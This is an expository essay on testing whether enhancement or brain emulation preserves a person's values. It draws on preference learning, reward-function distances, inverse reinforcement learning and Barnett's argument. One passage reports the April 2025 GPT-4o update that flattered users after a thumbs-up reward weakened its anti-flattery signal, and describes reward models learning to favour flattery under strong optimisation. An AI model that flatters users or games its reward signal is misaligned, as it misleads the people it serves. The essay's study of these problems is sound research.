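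Most of the steps are unfinished. Nobody knows how to find a person's mental models in a scan of her brain, or how to tell which pattern of activity stands for "rich". Extending a partial preference can be as hard as an open problem in philosophy. For example, someone who values happy conscious experience may not know which physical systems have it, and Armstrong agrees that standard machine learning cannot yet answer this. He also leaves open how to handle preferences that refer to themselves, such as a wish to reject any account a machine gives of one's preferences. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory preferences, and Armstrong says the exercise made him suspect there was a cleaner way to combine them. When he published the agenda, he estimated a little over a 10% chance that this approach would lead to a safe AI.

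Armstrong limits how far the AI may take people from their present state of mind, rather than aiming at exact preference, because he thinks people can come to endorse almost anything under enough pressure. His procedure would correct a bigot's factual errors but leave the bigotry. Applied to the researcher before and after treatment, it would probably find a large change, because she no longer has the mental models in which she cared most about medicine. An extrapolation of her volition might find no change, if she would always have chosen mathematics after enough thought. Two reasonable candidates for *P* could therefore give different results for the same patient.

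He also sees the result as something people construct, with some arbitrary choices, and hopes that all the sensible versions would avoid disaster. That may be good enough for guiding an AI, but it is less helpful for the test. If two sensible versions give noticeably different utility functions for the same untreated person, they may also differ on whether a treatment has changed her. Doctors can use one version for both measurements, but then the verdict may depend on which version they picked.

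### Kosoy's search for agents in the physical world

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, tries to define a utility function for any agent, whether human, animal or machine. A complete physical description of the world does not identify which atoms belong to an agent. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* therefore begins with a mathematical operation called the bridge transform, which takes a hypothesis about physical states and computations and determines which computations the universe is running. If a person's thinking is one of these computations, an AI could in principle find her in the description and then try to work out what she wants to achieve.

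Her proposal for answering that question compares the agent with random behaviour. If an agent is good at achieving some goal, few randomly chosen policies (rules for what to do in each situation) would achieve it as well. In outline, the score of a candidate utility function *U* is

2^(−*K*(*U*)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well as the agent, according to *U*),

where *K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *U*. The top line is there because some utility function fits any behaviour perfectly. One could say of a chess program that it wants to make exactly the moves it makes. That explanation needs a long list of moves, whereas "it wants to win" is short and already makes the program's play extremely unusual. Each extra bit of length halves the score, so a utility function that takes five more bits to write down must make the agent's success 32 times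 rarer to score as well.

The procedure takes a description of the physical world and returns a set of scored utility functions. Kosoy has used this procedure in a proposal for an AI that finds the agents whose actions led to its existence, works out which of them is its user, and helps that user. The utility function in that proposal is the user's, so the procedure could in principle serve as *P*.

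Critics of this approach say that a person whose choices go in a circle has no hidden utility function that she is failing to follow, and that there are many ways to assign her one. Supporters reply that a chess program clearly aims to win even if some of its moves are poor because it uses quick rules for them and a deep search for others. But we know what winning at chess is without inferring it from the program's moves. If the researcher regularly misses dinner with her family to stay in the laboratory, she may be failing at something she wants or doing what she wants. Kosoy's score would settle this by weighing simplicity against success, but nobody has shown that the result would match the choice she would make after reflection.

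Kosoy herself has said that the definition of the agents that led to an AI's existence may contain major conceptual errors, and that she had no concrete plan for identifying the user. She thinks the strongest objection is to the underlying theory's principle that running an additional computation can never make things worse, since most people would think it worse for a computer to run a mind in agony. More than a year after publishing the theory, she wrote that every solution she knew required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion. The length *K*(*U*) is impossible to compute in general, so anyone who used the score would need an approximation.

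### A change that keeps the ranking

Even if someone had a satisfactory *P*, the doctor would still have to choose *d* carefully. Suppose the researcher considers three outcomes: *A*, a cure for the childhood disease; *B*, a drug that slows it; and *C*, no progress.

| | *A* | *B* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility before the treatment | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Utility after the treatment | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

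She ranks the outcomes in the same order both times, so asking her to rank them would reveal no change. Now she has to choose between a project that is certain to produce the drug and one that has a 45% chance of producing the cure and will otherwise produce nothing. The second project has an expected utility of 0.45 both before and after the treatment. Before the treatment she would have chosen the drug, which was worth 0.5 to her. Afterwards the drug is worth 0.4, so she chooses the gamble. Measured by her earlier utilities, this choice lowers her expected utility by 0.05, a twentieth of the difference between a cure and no progress.

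A distance based only on rankings would be zero here despite the change. Subtracting the numbers directly also fails, because utilities of 100, 50 and 0 represent the same preference as 1, 0.5 and 0. But a simple distance works if the best outcome always has utility 1 and the worst 0. For each outcome, the difference is its earlier utility minus its later one, and the distance *d* is the largest difference minus the smallest. In the example the differences are 0, 0.1 and 0, so *d* is 0.1.

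No choice she makes by her later utilities can then result in a loss of more than 0.1 by her earlier ones. Suppose she rejects gamble *X* and takes gamble *Y*. Her loss is the expected earlier utility of *X* minus that of *Y*. Because each earlier utility is the later utility plus a difference, this loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the expected *later* utility of *X* minus that of *Y*, which cannot be positive, since she chose *Y*. The second is the expected difference for *X* minus that for *Y*, which cannot exceed the gap between the largest difference and the smallest. The loss comes close to 0.1 if the second project has just over a 40% chance of success, because she then gives up 0.5 for slightly more than 0.4.

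### Distances between reward functions

Most decisions come in sequences. AI researchers have developed ways to measure the distance between reward functions for such decisions, because they need to compare the reward functions that machines learn with the ones people intended. The usual check is to train an agent on the learned reward function and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can mislead. For example, a user ranks three states, and the agent learns the right favourite but swaps the other two. The agent goes to the favourite, so it appears to have learned perfectly. If the favourite later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to the state the user likes least. A doctor who only watches how the treated researcher behaves could miss a change in preferences in the same way.

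The authors therefore compare the reward functions directly, with a distance that they call EPIC. It has to ignore differences that cannot affect what an agent should do. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one such difference. Another is *potential shaping*, in which the agent gets a bonus on entering a state and loses the equivalent on leaving it. A child who receives a coin whenever she enters the library, and returns it whenever she goes out, gains nothing by going in and out. EPIC first converts each reward function into a standard form that is the same however much shaping someone has added. It then computes the correlation *ρ* between the two standard forms over a sample of possible steps, and the distance is

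√((1 − *ρ*) / 2).

This is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exactly opposed ones. The same formula, applied directly to the researcher's three utilities, gives about 0.06 for the change in the table. If she had instead swapped *B* and *C*, so that *C* had utility 0.5 and *B* had 0, it would give 0.5.

Gleave and colleagues prove that acting as well as possible by reward function *R*₂, when *R*₁ is correct, costs at most

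16 × *K* × ‖*R*₁‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − *γ*).

Here ‖*R*₁‖ measures the size of the rewards, and *γ* is the number below 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step further into the future. *K* is the largest factor by which the best policies for the two reward functions visit any step more often than the sample does. If the sample covers every step equally, *K* is at most the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 100,000 for 10 actions and 100 states. For rewards between 0 and 1, the distance might have to be below about one millionth before the theorem ruled anything out.

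*K* matters even more for enhancement. If the treated researcher enters situations missing from the sample, no finite *K* exists, so there is no bound. The sample must therefore include situations that nobody has yet experienced, and *P* must give reliable answers about them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), by Blake Wulfe and colleagues, points out that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions on steps unlike those in their training data, where the functions' outputs may be wrong. Their alternative uses information about which steps can follow one another. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) develops another distance for samples that contain only a small fraction of the possible steps.

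The strongest guarantees come from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, who define a whole family of distances. A STARC distance puts each reward function into a standard form, rescales it to a standard size and then measures how far apart the results are. It is zero exactly when the two reward functions put all policies in the same order. If an agent moves from one policy to any other that *R*₂ rates at least as highly, its loss by *R*₁ is at most

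*k* × (best − worst) × STARC distance,

where "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest totals that any policy can achieve by *R*₁, and *k* is a constant for the environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower limit. If the distance is large, there is some such move that causes a proportionately large loss. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. They tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC.

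These theorems help clarify the argument that human value is fragile. If the STARC distance is small enough, even an enormously powerful agent can lose only a small fraction of what it could have achieved by the earlier standard. That fraction can still be a great deal, since 1% of what a civilisation could do with a galaxy might exceed everything it could do on Earth. Someone who has lost the capacity for boredom may have a preference far from her old one by STARC distance, however slight the change in her brain. Fragility is then the claim about *P* that small changes to a person can produce large changes in her preference, and improving *d* cannot settle whether that is true.

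The lower limit holds only if the distance depends on the environment. Gleave and colleagues observe that no distance can guarantee a loss in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing which states can follow which actions. To apply their distance to a person, the doctor must therefore assume what kind of life the person will lead. If the treatment changed only the researcher's views about how to govern a planet, the distance would be zero for someone who will always work in a laboratory, but might be large for an emulation that could come to power.

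Estimating the distance is difficult too. In one experiment, Skalse and colleagues compared reward functions for a simulated arm that reaches for a target. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent functions, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 between two exact opposites. They think the estimates were too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, which turns all random error into extra distance. The estimates for the four pairs they compared were still in the expected order. A doctor with such a method might be able to tell which of two treatments changed a patient's preference more, but could not conclude from an estimate of 0.9 that either had changed it at all.

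Errors in *P* add to this uncertainty, but a proper distance limits how much, because going from one preference to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. If each estimate of the researcher's preference is within 0.01 of the truth and the two estimates are 0.02 apart, her true preferences before and after the treatment are at most 0.04 apart. To use this bound, the doctor must know that the estimates are within 0.01 of the truth. Programmers who wrote a reward function can check a learned copy against the original. No such original exists for a person, so the doctor could not put a figure on the error without first having a definition of what the estimates were meant to match.

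## What can be learned about preferences from behaviour

A doctor comparing the researcher's preferences before and after treatment would probably start with her behaviour, because it is the easiest evidence to collect. Economists have long inferred preferences from behaviour. In Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, a shopper who buys tea when she could have afforded coffee shows that she prefers tea. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to long sequences of actions.

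The program starts with a record of what a person does and a description of her environment. The description lists the situations she can be in, the actions open to her in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. To infer what she wants, the program also needs a *behavioural model*, a rule for how someone with a given reward function would act. It then searches for a reward function that would produce the recorded behaviour under that rule.

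Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three models that researchers use most. In the *optimality* model, the person always does what is best by her reward function. In the *Boltzmann* model she makes mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

probability of an action ∝ exp(*β* × *Q*).

Here *Q* is the total reward she can expect if she takes the action and then acts as well as possible, and *β* measures how reliably she picks the better action. In the *maximum causal entropy* model, she seeks both high reward and random behaviour, and balances one against the other.

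For example, the researcher can spend each evening in the laboratory or go home for dinner with her family, and she stays four evenings out of five. Under the Boltzmann model, the ratio of 4 to 1 equals exp(*β* × the difference in *Q*), so *β* times the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the program infers that she prefers to stay. Under the optimality model, she must instead find the two options equally good, because she chooses both in the same situation. Neither model allows for the possibility that she prefers dinner but loses track of time.

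Even with the right model, several reward functions may fit a person's behaviour. If she arrives at work early, she may like the quiet or dislike the traffic. This kind of ambiguity can often be resolved with more observation. For example, a program could check whether she still arrives early in a town without traffic.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn if he does not know in advance how rational the person is. They use the word *planner* for whatever connects her reward function to her behaviour, including her skill, her biases and her lapses of attention. A planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy *π*:

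*p*(*R*) = *π*.

Suppose an observer has perfect knowledge of the environment and of a person's policy *π*, which is what she would do in every situation. He still cannot work out her reward function *R* or the planner *p* that turns *R* into actions, much as someone who knows that two numbers multiply to 12 cannot tell what the numbers are. Every reward function fits her behaviour, because for any *R* there is a planner that ignores it and follows *π* anyway.

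Three of the pairs that fit are extreme. Suppose the researcher stays in the laboratory on Friday and misses dinner. The table compares the extreme explanations with an ordinary one.

| Explanation | What she wants on Friday | How she chooses | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | To stay | Always picks what she wants most | Keep the laboratory open later |
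| Perfectly anti-rational | To go home | Always picks what she wants least | Make her do the opposite of what she chooses |
| No preferences | Nothing | Follows fixed habits | Nothing |
| Ordinary | To go home | Usually picks well, but loses track of time | Remind her at six o'clock |

An observer builds the rational explanation by giving a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. He builds the anti-rational one by giving −1 to whatever she does. All four explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere, including what she says, since answering a question is also an action. If she says on Saturday that she wishes she had gone home, the rational explanation is that she wanted to say so.

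Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible. Since every reward function fits a person's behaviour, the assistant cannot rule that one out by watching her.

### Why simplicity does not help

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the same program length *K* that appears in Kosoy's score.

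1. No pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces, because anyone who has the pair can get the policy by adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function".
2. A programmer who has the policy can build each extreme pair by adding a few lines.
3. So the extreme pairs are within a few lines of being the simplest that fit.

If each addition costs at most *c* bits, then for every pair that fits,

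*K*(extreme pair) ≤ *K*(*π*) + *c* ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + 2*c*.

The ordinary explanation is probably longer, because it has to record which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to contain thousands of such facts. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Nobody has defined a reasonable explanation, so the claim that such explanations are longer is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann say.

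Another of their results does not depend on that conjecture. Reversing both parts of the ordinary explanation gives one in which the researcher wants to avoid her family but fails in exactly the way that makes her seem to love them. This explanation describes the same behaviour and takes only two extra minus signs to write, so we cannot use a rule that favours short explanations to distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite.

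These results assume a programming language in which the extra lines are short. The ordinary explanation could be written as a single character in a language contrived for that purpose, but the language's designer would already have to know the right explanation.

### A slightly wrong model of human error

Most researchers avoid the problem by choosing a behavioural model in advance. No model is exactly right, so it matters how much its errors affect the result. Skalse and Abate first ask when a program will still find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The optimality model tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model tolerates a good deal, since it gives the right best policies for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It can therefore handle random slips but be badly wrong about habits. For example, it fails for a researcher who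 prefers dinner but misses it four evenings in five, because her most common action is the mistake.

If the program must rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, its Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the value of *β*. Identifying the best policy would be enough to say which of two careers the researcher prefers, but comparing her preferences before and after treatment requires the full ranking.

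In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error in an inferred reward function with a STARC distance, scaled so that 0 means equivalent and 1 means exactly opposed. They prove that if the assumed discount rate differs even slightly from the person's own, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, at which two reward functions are almost unrelated. The same is true of small mistakes about what the person's actions lead to.

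Potential shaping helps to explain why. Suppose a reward function gives 990,000 for entering a room and subtracts 1,000,000 for leaving it at the next step. If a person values a reward at the next step at 0.99 times the same reward now, the penalty is worth 990,000 when she enters, so it cancels the reward. If she values it at 0.991 times, the penalty is worth 991,000, and the visit leaves her 1,000 worse off. If her other rewards lie between 0 and 1, she will then give up almost any of them to avoid the room. A program that assumes 0.99 cannot distinguish this reward function from one that ignores the room. Economists' estimates of human discount rates vary by far more than 0.001, and many people do not discount at a constant rate.

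The example is far-fetched, since few people have rewards of a million hidden in this way. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the search to a smaller set of reward functions might avoid such cases, but the developer would then have to know that the true reward function was in the set. Their theorems are about guarantees, and a program without a guarantee may still do well on ordinary people.

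They also show that slight errors in the observed behaviour can lead to serious errors in the inferred preferences. Someone with a faint preference for the laboratory might stay there on 501 evenings in 1,000, and someone with the opposite preference on 499, so an observer could easily confuse the two. STARC distances count this confusion as a complete reversal because they rescale all preferences to a standard size, though a mistake about so weak a preference might hardly matter to either person.

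Even if the behavioural model is exactly right, none of the standard models guarantees that the inferred reward function will still be correct when actions have different effects. Enhancement changes the effects of a person's actions, because experiments that would have failed now succeed. A reward function inferred from the researcher's behaviour before enhancement might therefore be wrong about her life afterwards, even if it fitted everything she had done.

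### Unchanged behaviour

So a person may act exactly as she did before an intervention and yet have different preferences. If *p* and *R* describe her before the intervention, and *p*′ and *R*′ describe her after it, then *p*(*R*) and *p*′(*R*′) can be the same policy even if *R* and *R*′ are very different.

Imagine that before her treatment the researcher preferred dinner at home and missed it because she lost track of time. The treatment gives her an excellent sense of time, but she still stays late four evenings in five. Losing track of time no longer explains this, so she has probably come to prefer the laboratory. If her old preference had survived, she would have started going home. A doctor who looked only for changes in behaviour would therefore approve this treatment even though it altered her preference, and would reject a treatment that kept her preference and let her act on it.

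Unchanged behaviour is better evidence of unchanged preferences if nothing has affected the planner. If a patient takes an antibiotic and goes on living as before, her doctor has little reason to suspect that her preferences and her planner have both changed in ways that cancel out. But an enhancement is meant to change the planner, so the doctor should expect different behaviour even if it works perfectly and preserves her preferences.

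### Whether modest assumptions are enough

People infer what others want every day, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they cannot have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The optimistic reply to the theorem is that a few such assumptions remove most of the ambiguity.

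If we assume that people do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the anti-rational explanation and the explanation with no preferences. Kosoy's score has this assumption built in, because it treats success at a goal as evidence that the agent has the goal. If we also assume that people want similar things in similar situations, a reward function that merely lists what the researcher does becomes implausible. The remaining question is whether she would rather be in the laboratory or at dinner. If calm regret is usually a sign of error, her remark on Saturday is evidence that she would rather be at dinner.

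Experiments give the reply some support. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes work by Chan and colleagues, who tested many models of human bias. They found that inaccurate models can cause large errors, which shrink as the models improve. Other researchers have inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Learning the biases from data is harder. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward function in two steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

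A list of such assumptions, with a program that applies them, is a formal theory in the sense of a procedure, though a partial and approximate one. The researcher's friends rely on similar assumptions as common sense, without writing them down. So the reply shows that a theory can be useful before it is complete, but it does not show that observers can do without assumptions about which actions are mistakes.

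The assumptions also come from experience with unenhanced people. Calm regret may be a good sign of error in most people, but a treatment could remove the capacity for regret or make the researcher regret whatever her new colleagues disapprove of. Before relying on her regret, the doctor would need some reason to think that it still indicates error after the treatment.

### Models that learn human judgements

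Developers of current AI systems rarely write such assumptions down in detail. They train a model on a large number of human judgements and hope that it picks up the pattern. A *reward model*, the usual product of reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard version, the developers adjust the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer *A* to answer *B* is

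1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)))).

This is the Boltzmann model again, with two actions and *β* equal to 1. If 80% of people prefer *A*, its score is about 1.39 higher than the alternative's, as in the example of the researcher's evenings. Reward models therefore also handle random slips but not habits. If most people prefer the more flattering of two answers, the model learns to score flattery higher.

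Another method is to ask a language model what people would approve of. The Delphi project trained a model to do this on 1.75 million moral judgements. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the judgements came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States, so Delphi predicts what a particular group would approve of. General-purpose models learn from far more text and need no special training to answer such questions.

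### Barnett's argument

The success of these models led to a dispute about how hard the problem had been. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) distinguishes between an AI understanding human values, specifying them, and caring about them. An AI understands them if the knowledge is somewhere inside it, and specifies them if people can ask it how good an outcome is and get a usable answer. An AI that only understood human values could lie about them or stay silent.

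Barnett says that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute never doubted that a very capable AI would understand human values, but expected those values to be hard to specify. He cites Nate Soares, who wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". He also cites Yudkowsky's story of a man who wishes for his mother to be further from a burning building. A machine that took the wish literally might throw her out of the building, because the man did not mention her health. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett infers that later models could soon serve as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as an ordinary person. He does not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

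In a later preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the essay that contains the story, Yudkowsky replies that the essay was about how much information an AI's goals must contain, and that he never doubted an AI could predict human values. A short instruction such as "ask the language model what is good" seems to greatly reduce that information. One critic answered that "phone a random person and ask what is good" is also short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Another participant thought the comparison unfair, because a person on the phone would be too slow and lack the context, whereas a language model could follow an AI's reasoning as it happened.

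A more important disagreement was about how high the standard should be. Critics said it is easy to know what to do when a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre. They thought the hard part was specifying something that would still be good after a very powerful machine had pursued it as far as possible, and that people's answers to everyday dilemmas do not provide such a specification. Barnett anticipated this objection and thought the standard was unreasonably high and stricter than the earlier essays had implied. He asked what careful people could do here that models would still be unable to do in a few years. One critic suggested that a model trained only on text from before 1990 would not invent anything like coherent extrapolated volition, but admitted that this was only loosely related to the question.

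Barnett and his critics were partly talking about different things. Barnett's function reports ordinary preferences, and he had good evidence that language models contain a lot of information about those. His critics wanted something closer to exact preference. If the researcher stopped caring whether her children were in pain, a language model could probably detect the change from her diary. But if it were asked whether her move to mathematics had preserved her values, it could only produce an opinion like those her friends had already given.

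The evidence about learned models weakens one argument that human values are fragile. The essay *but exactly how complex and fragile* compares the usual examples of slightly wrong values to a description of a face that leaves out the nostrils. Someone writing a description by hand might forget them, but a program that has learned from photographs will include them. Learned values may therefore mostly give considerations the wrong weight rather than omit them. This is a reasonable guess for cases in the training data, but less so for cases unlike any of them.

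### How well models predict moral judgements

The best-known figure in favour of the models is a correlation of 0.95, found in 2023, between GPT-3.5's ratings and human participants' ratings of 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports this result but disputes the conclusion that models can stand in for human participants.

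A model can achieve a correlation this high and still make important errors. If the scenarios range from murder to helping a neighbour, it can score well by getting the obvious cases right. Correlation also doesn't detect exaggeration, since a model that doubled every difference between human ratings would still correlate perfectly with them. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this kind of exaggeration on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about self-driving cars answered by people from more than 200 countries and territories. Larger models' answers closely matched overall human preferences but were almost certain where people were divided. The match was also closer in some languages than in others.

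The choice of test cases can also make models look better than they are. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) criticises a comparison in which language models beat people at recognising moral content in text, because the comparison included only cases on which a strict majority of human labellers agreed. The paper also notes that smaller models match human labels with enough training data but do poorly on new subjects.

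Other recent tests changed something that should have been irrelevant. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that inducing positive emotions in seven models made them more approving of situations from two datasets, while negative emotions made them less approving. The effect reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements and was smaller in more capable models. The models may have copied this fault from human writing, since people's moods also affect their judgements. It would still make the models unreliable for measuring the effect of a treatment, because they might judge a cheerful account of the researcher's new life differently from a gloomy account of the same facts.

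It is unclear whether more capable models agree more with people. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely. But Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave a wide range of models a standard questionnaire about sources of moral concern, such as harm, fairness and loyalty. The models differed from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people, and the differences grew with capability. A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that models judge acts much as people do but attribute different motives to those who perform them.

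Most of these studies compare a model with the average of many people, but the doctor needs to know about one person. If 60% of people would choose medicine over mathematics, a model that always predicts medicine is usually right. The doctor still can't use it to tell whether this researcher was always among the other 40%.

### Reward models under strong optimisation

Predicting judgements about ordinary cases is easier than guiding a search, because a longer search is more likely to find the reward model's mistakes. A reward model might be right about 9,999 answers in 10,000 but give the remaining one, which is terrible, the highest score. If a developer has an AI write 10 answers and keeps the one with the best score, the chance of keeping a terrible one is about 0.1%. With 10,000 answers the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is almost 100%.

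Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured this effect in 2022. People could not have judged enough answers, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) took their place. The experimenters used its judgements to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then searched for answers that the smaller ones scored highly. As the search grew stronger, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell. When the AI wrote many answers and kept the best, the large model's score followed the curve

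*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the search has moved the AI's answers from its usual ones, and *α* and *β* are constants for each reward model (this *β* is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann model). The score peaks when *d* is *α*/2*β* and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the fall. Because a model stood in for people, the experiment could not show how far the large model itself differed from what people want.

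On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. The automated test results had looked good, and users in a trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Using informal judgement, the testers had noticed a change in values that the measurements missed, though they could not say exactly what was wrong.

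A test for value preservation could fail in the same way. Suppose engineers design 10,000 versions of an enhancement, have a language model rate how well each would preserve the patient's values, and choose the version with the highest rating. Because they selected for a high rating, they may have found a version whose damage the model cannot detect. A good rating would be much stronger evidence if they had designed a single version for other reasons and used the model only to check it.

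## Judging whether an emulation keeps a person's values

A program can check a copy of a text file against the original, character by character, even if nobody has read the file. If every character matches, the copy contains whatever the original contained. Some defenders of emulation apply the same reasoning to brains. Suppose engineers copy the medical researcher's brain instead of treating it. Let *h* describe her and *h*′ describe the copy. If *h* and *h*′ are the same, then *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*′) for every map *P* from people to preferences, so the engineers do not need to know which *P* is correct, or whether anyone will ever find it. Exact copying is therefore an exception to the claim that nobody can hold constant what they cannot define.

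In practice the descriptions would differ, since the researcher's brain is made of cells and her emulation runs on computer chips. The argument has to assume that a person's preference depends on how her brain works and not on its material. It also requires the emulation to respond to every situation as she would have, allowing for the variation in her own responses, since she would not respond identically twice. These situations include long series of events, because two people who give the same answers today might learn different lessons from the next ten years.

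Armstrong and Mindermann showed that different preferences can produce the same behaviour, but this would hardly matter if an emulation met this condition. The emulation would pursue what the researcher would have pursued, whichever preferences explained her behaviour. But engineers can test only a few situations, and they need a reason to expect a match in the rest. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, find that reason in the copy's internal workings. They call a model a *simulation* if it only matches the original's outputs, and an *emulation* if it does so by reproducing the processes that caused them, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on the researcher's diary would be a simulation. It might imitate her style and opinions well, but if someone asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent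 an answer, whereas an emulation would remember the event or report that it could not.

Carl Shulman argues that an emulation that works at all should have motivations close to the original's. Developers of other kinds of AI can make a system very capable while getting its goals wrong, and developers in competition are tempted to do so. An emulation's abilities and motivations come from the same scan, so its developers are less able to get one without the other. Shulman accepts that a poor emulation might resemble a person with brain damage, but he expects the trade-off between speed and safety to be milder than for other kinds of AI.

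Medical evidence suggests that this argument is better at ruling out alien values than moderately altered ones. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an online essay, notes that patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, and that common antidepressants alter emotional processing without stopping anyone from thinking. An emulation could likewise hold a conversation and do useful work while caring about somewhat different things.

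### Where copying can fail

Scanning is the first source of error. To map every connection, technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them. Software then traces the neurons through the images. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) reports that manual checks of a fly larva's reconstructed brain suggested that the software had missed some connections. In a human, such omissions could erase or distort memories. Engineers could detect some of this damage without a theory of preference by asking the emulation about events that the researcher had described before the scan. They could not check memories she had never mentioned, and if the scan had missed something important, they could not rescan her brain, because the process destroys it.

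A scan can also be accurate but record the wrong things. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* that a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which, is probably not enough because it omits chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which can change how a neuron behaves or silence a whole circuit. Doctors use drugs that act on these chemicals to change patients' moods and motives, so an emulation that lacked the chemicals might well have different motives. Mandelbaum also considers the possibility that desire requires feeling and that feeling requires living tissue. Emulations might then have no desires, in which case he thinks they would do nothing on their own. Observers would easily notice total inactivity, but they might not notice if the emulation were only a little less curious than the researcher had been.

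A brain's learning rules are harder to check. Most existing brain models have fixed connection strengths, so they cannot form new memories. An emulation meant to work for years needs rules for changing those strengths, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that slightly wrong rules could alter its learning, emotional control and personality. If a connection that should keep a constant strength grew by 0.1% a day, it would double in just under two years. Tests in the first week would find nothing, and later tests would lack a proper comparison because nobody would know how the researcher herself would have changed by then. Engineers could compare the emulation with unscanned people of her age and profession, which might reveal a large change but not a small one.

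Mandelbaum thinks that supplying an emulation with artificial senses, limbs and objects to handle would be much easier than copying the brain, but these alone would not reproduce the body's hormones, hunger and fatigue. If the researcher kept her weekends free partly because she was exhausted by Friday, an emulation that never tired might give them up. Engineers could test this explanation by simulating fatigue and seeing whether she wanted her weekends back. The test would identify the cause of the change, but it would not show whether she had valued rest or only needed it.

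Linssen and Koene expect personality, desires and goals to shift after someone leaves a biological body, so they suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload. Early testing helps separate copying errors from the effects of a new life, but someone still has to judge those effects. A perfect copy would react to a strange environment exactly as the original would have, so it would pass every comparison with the original even if the environment corrupted it. The medical researcher might become callous after years among copies of herself, and a faithful emulation would too.

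Running an emulation faster changes its circumstances, though it does not by itself change what the emulation computes. At a thousand times human speed, the emulation would live through a thousand years in one calendar year, and everyone outside would seem almost motionless to it. Engineers could restart a copy and observe how such a life changed it. But they would have no record of how a human normally changes over a thousand years, so they would need some other standard to tell growth in its values from drift.

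Hanson warned that making many copies of emulations could shift the population's mix of values, and no test of a single copy can reveal that shift. Counting the copies doesn't require a theory of preference, but deciding which mix is acceptable is partly a political question about how much weight each person's values should get.

### Testing the copy

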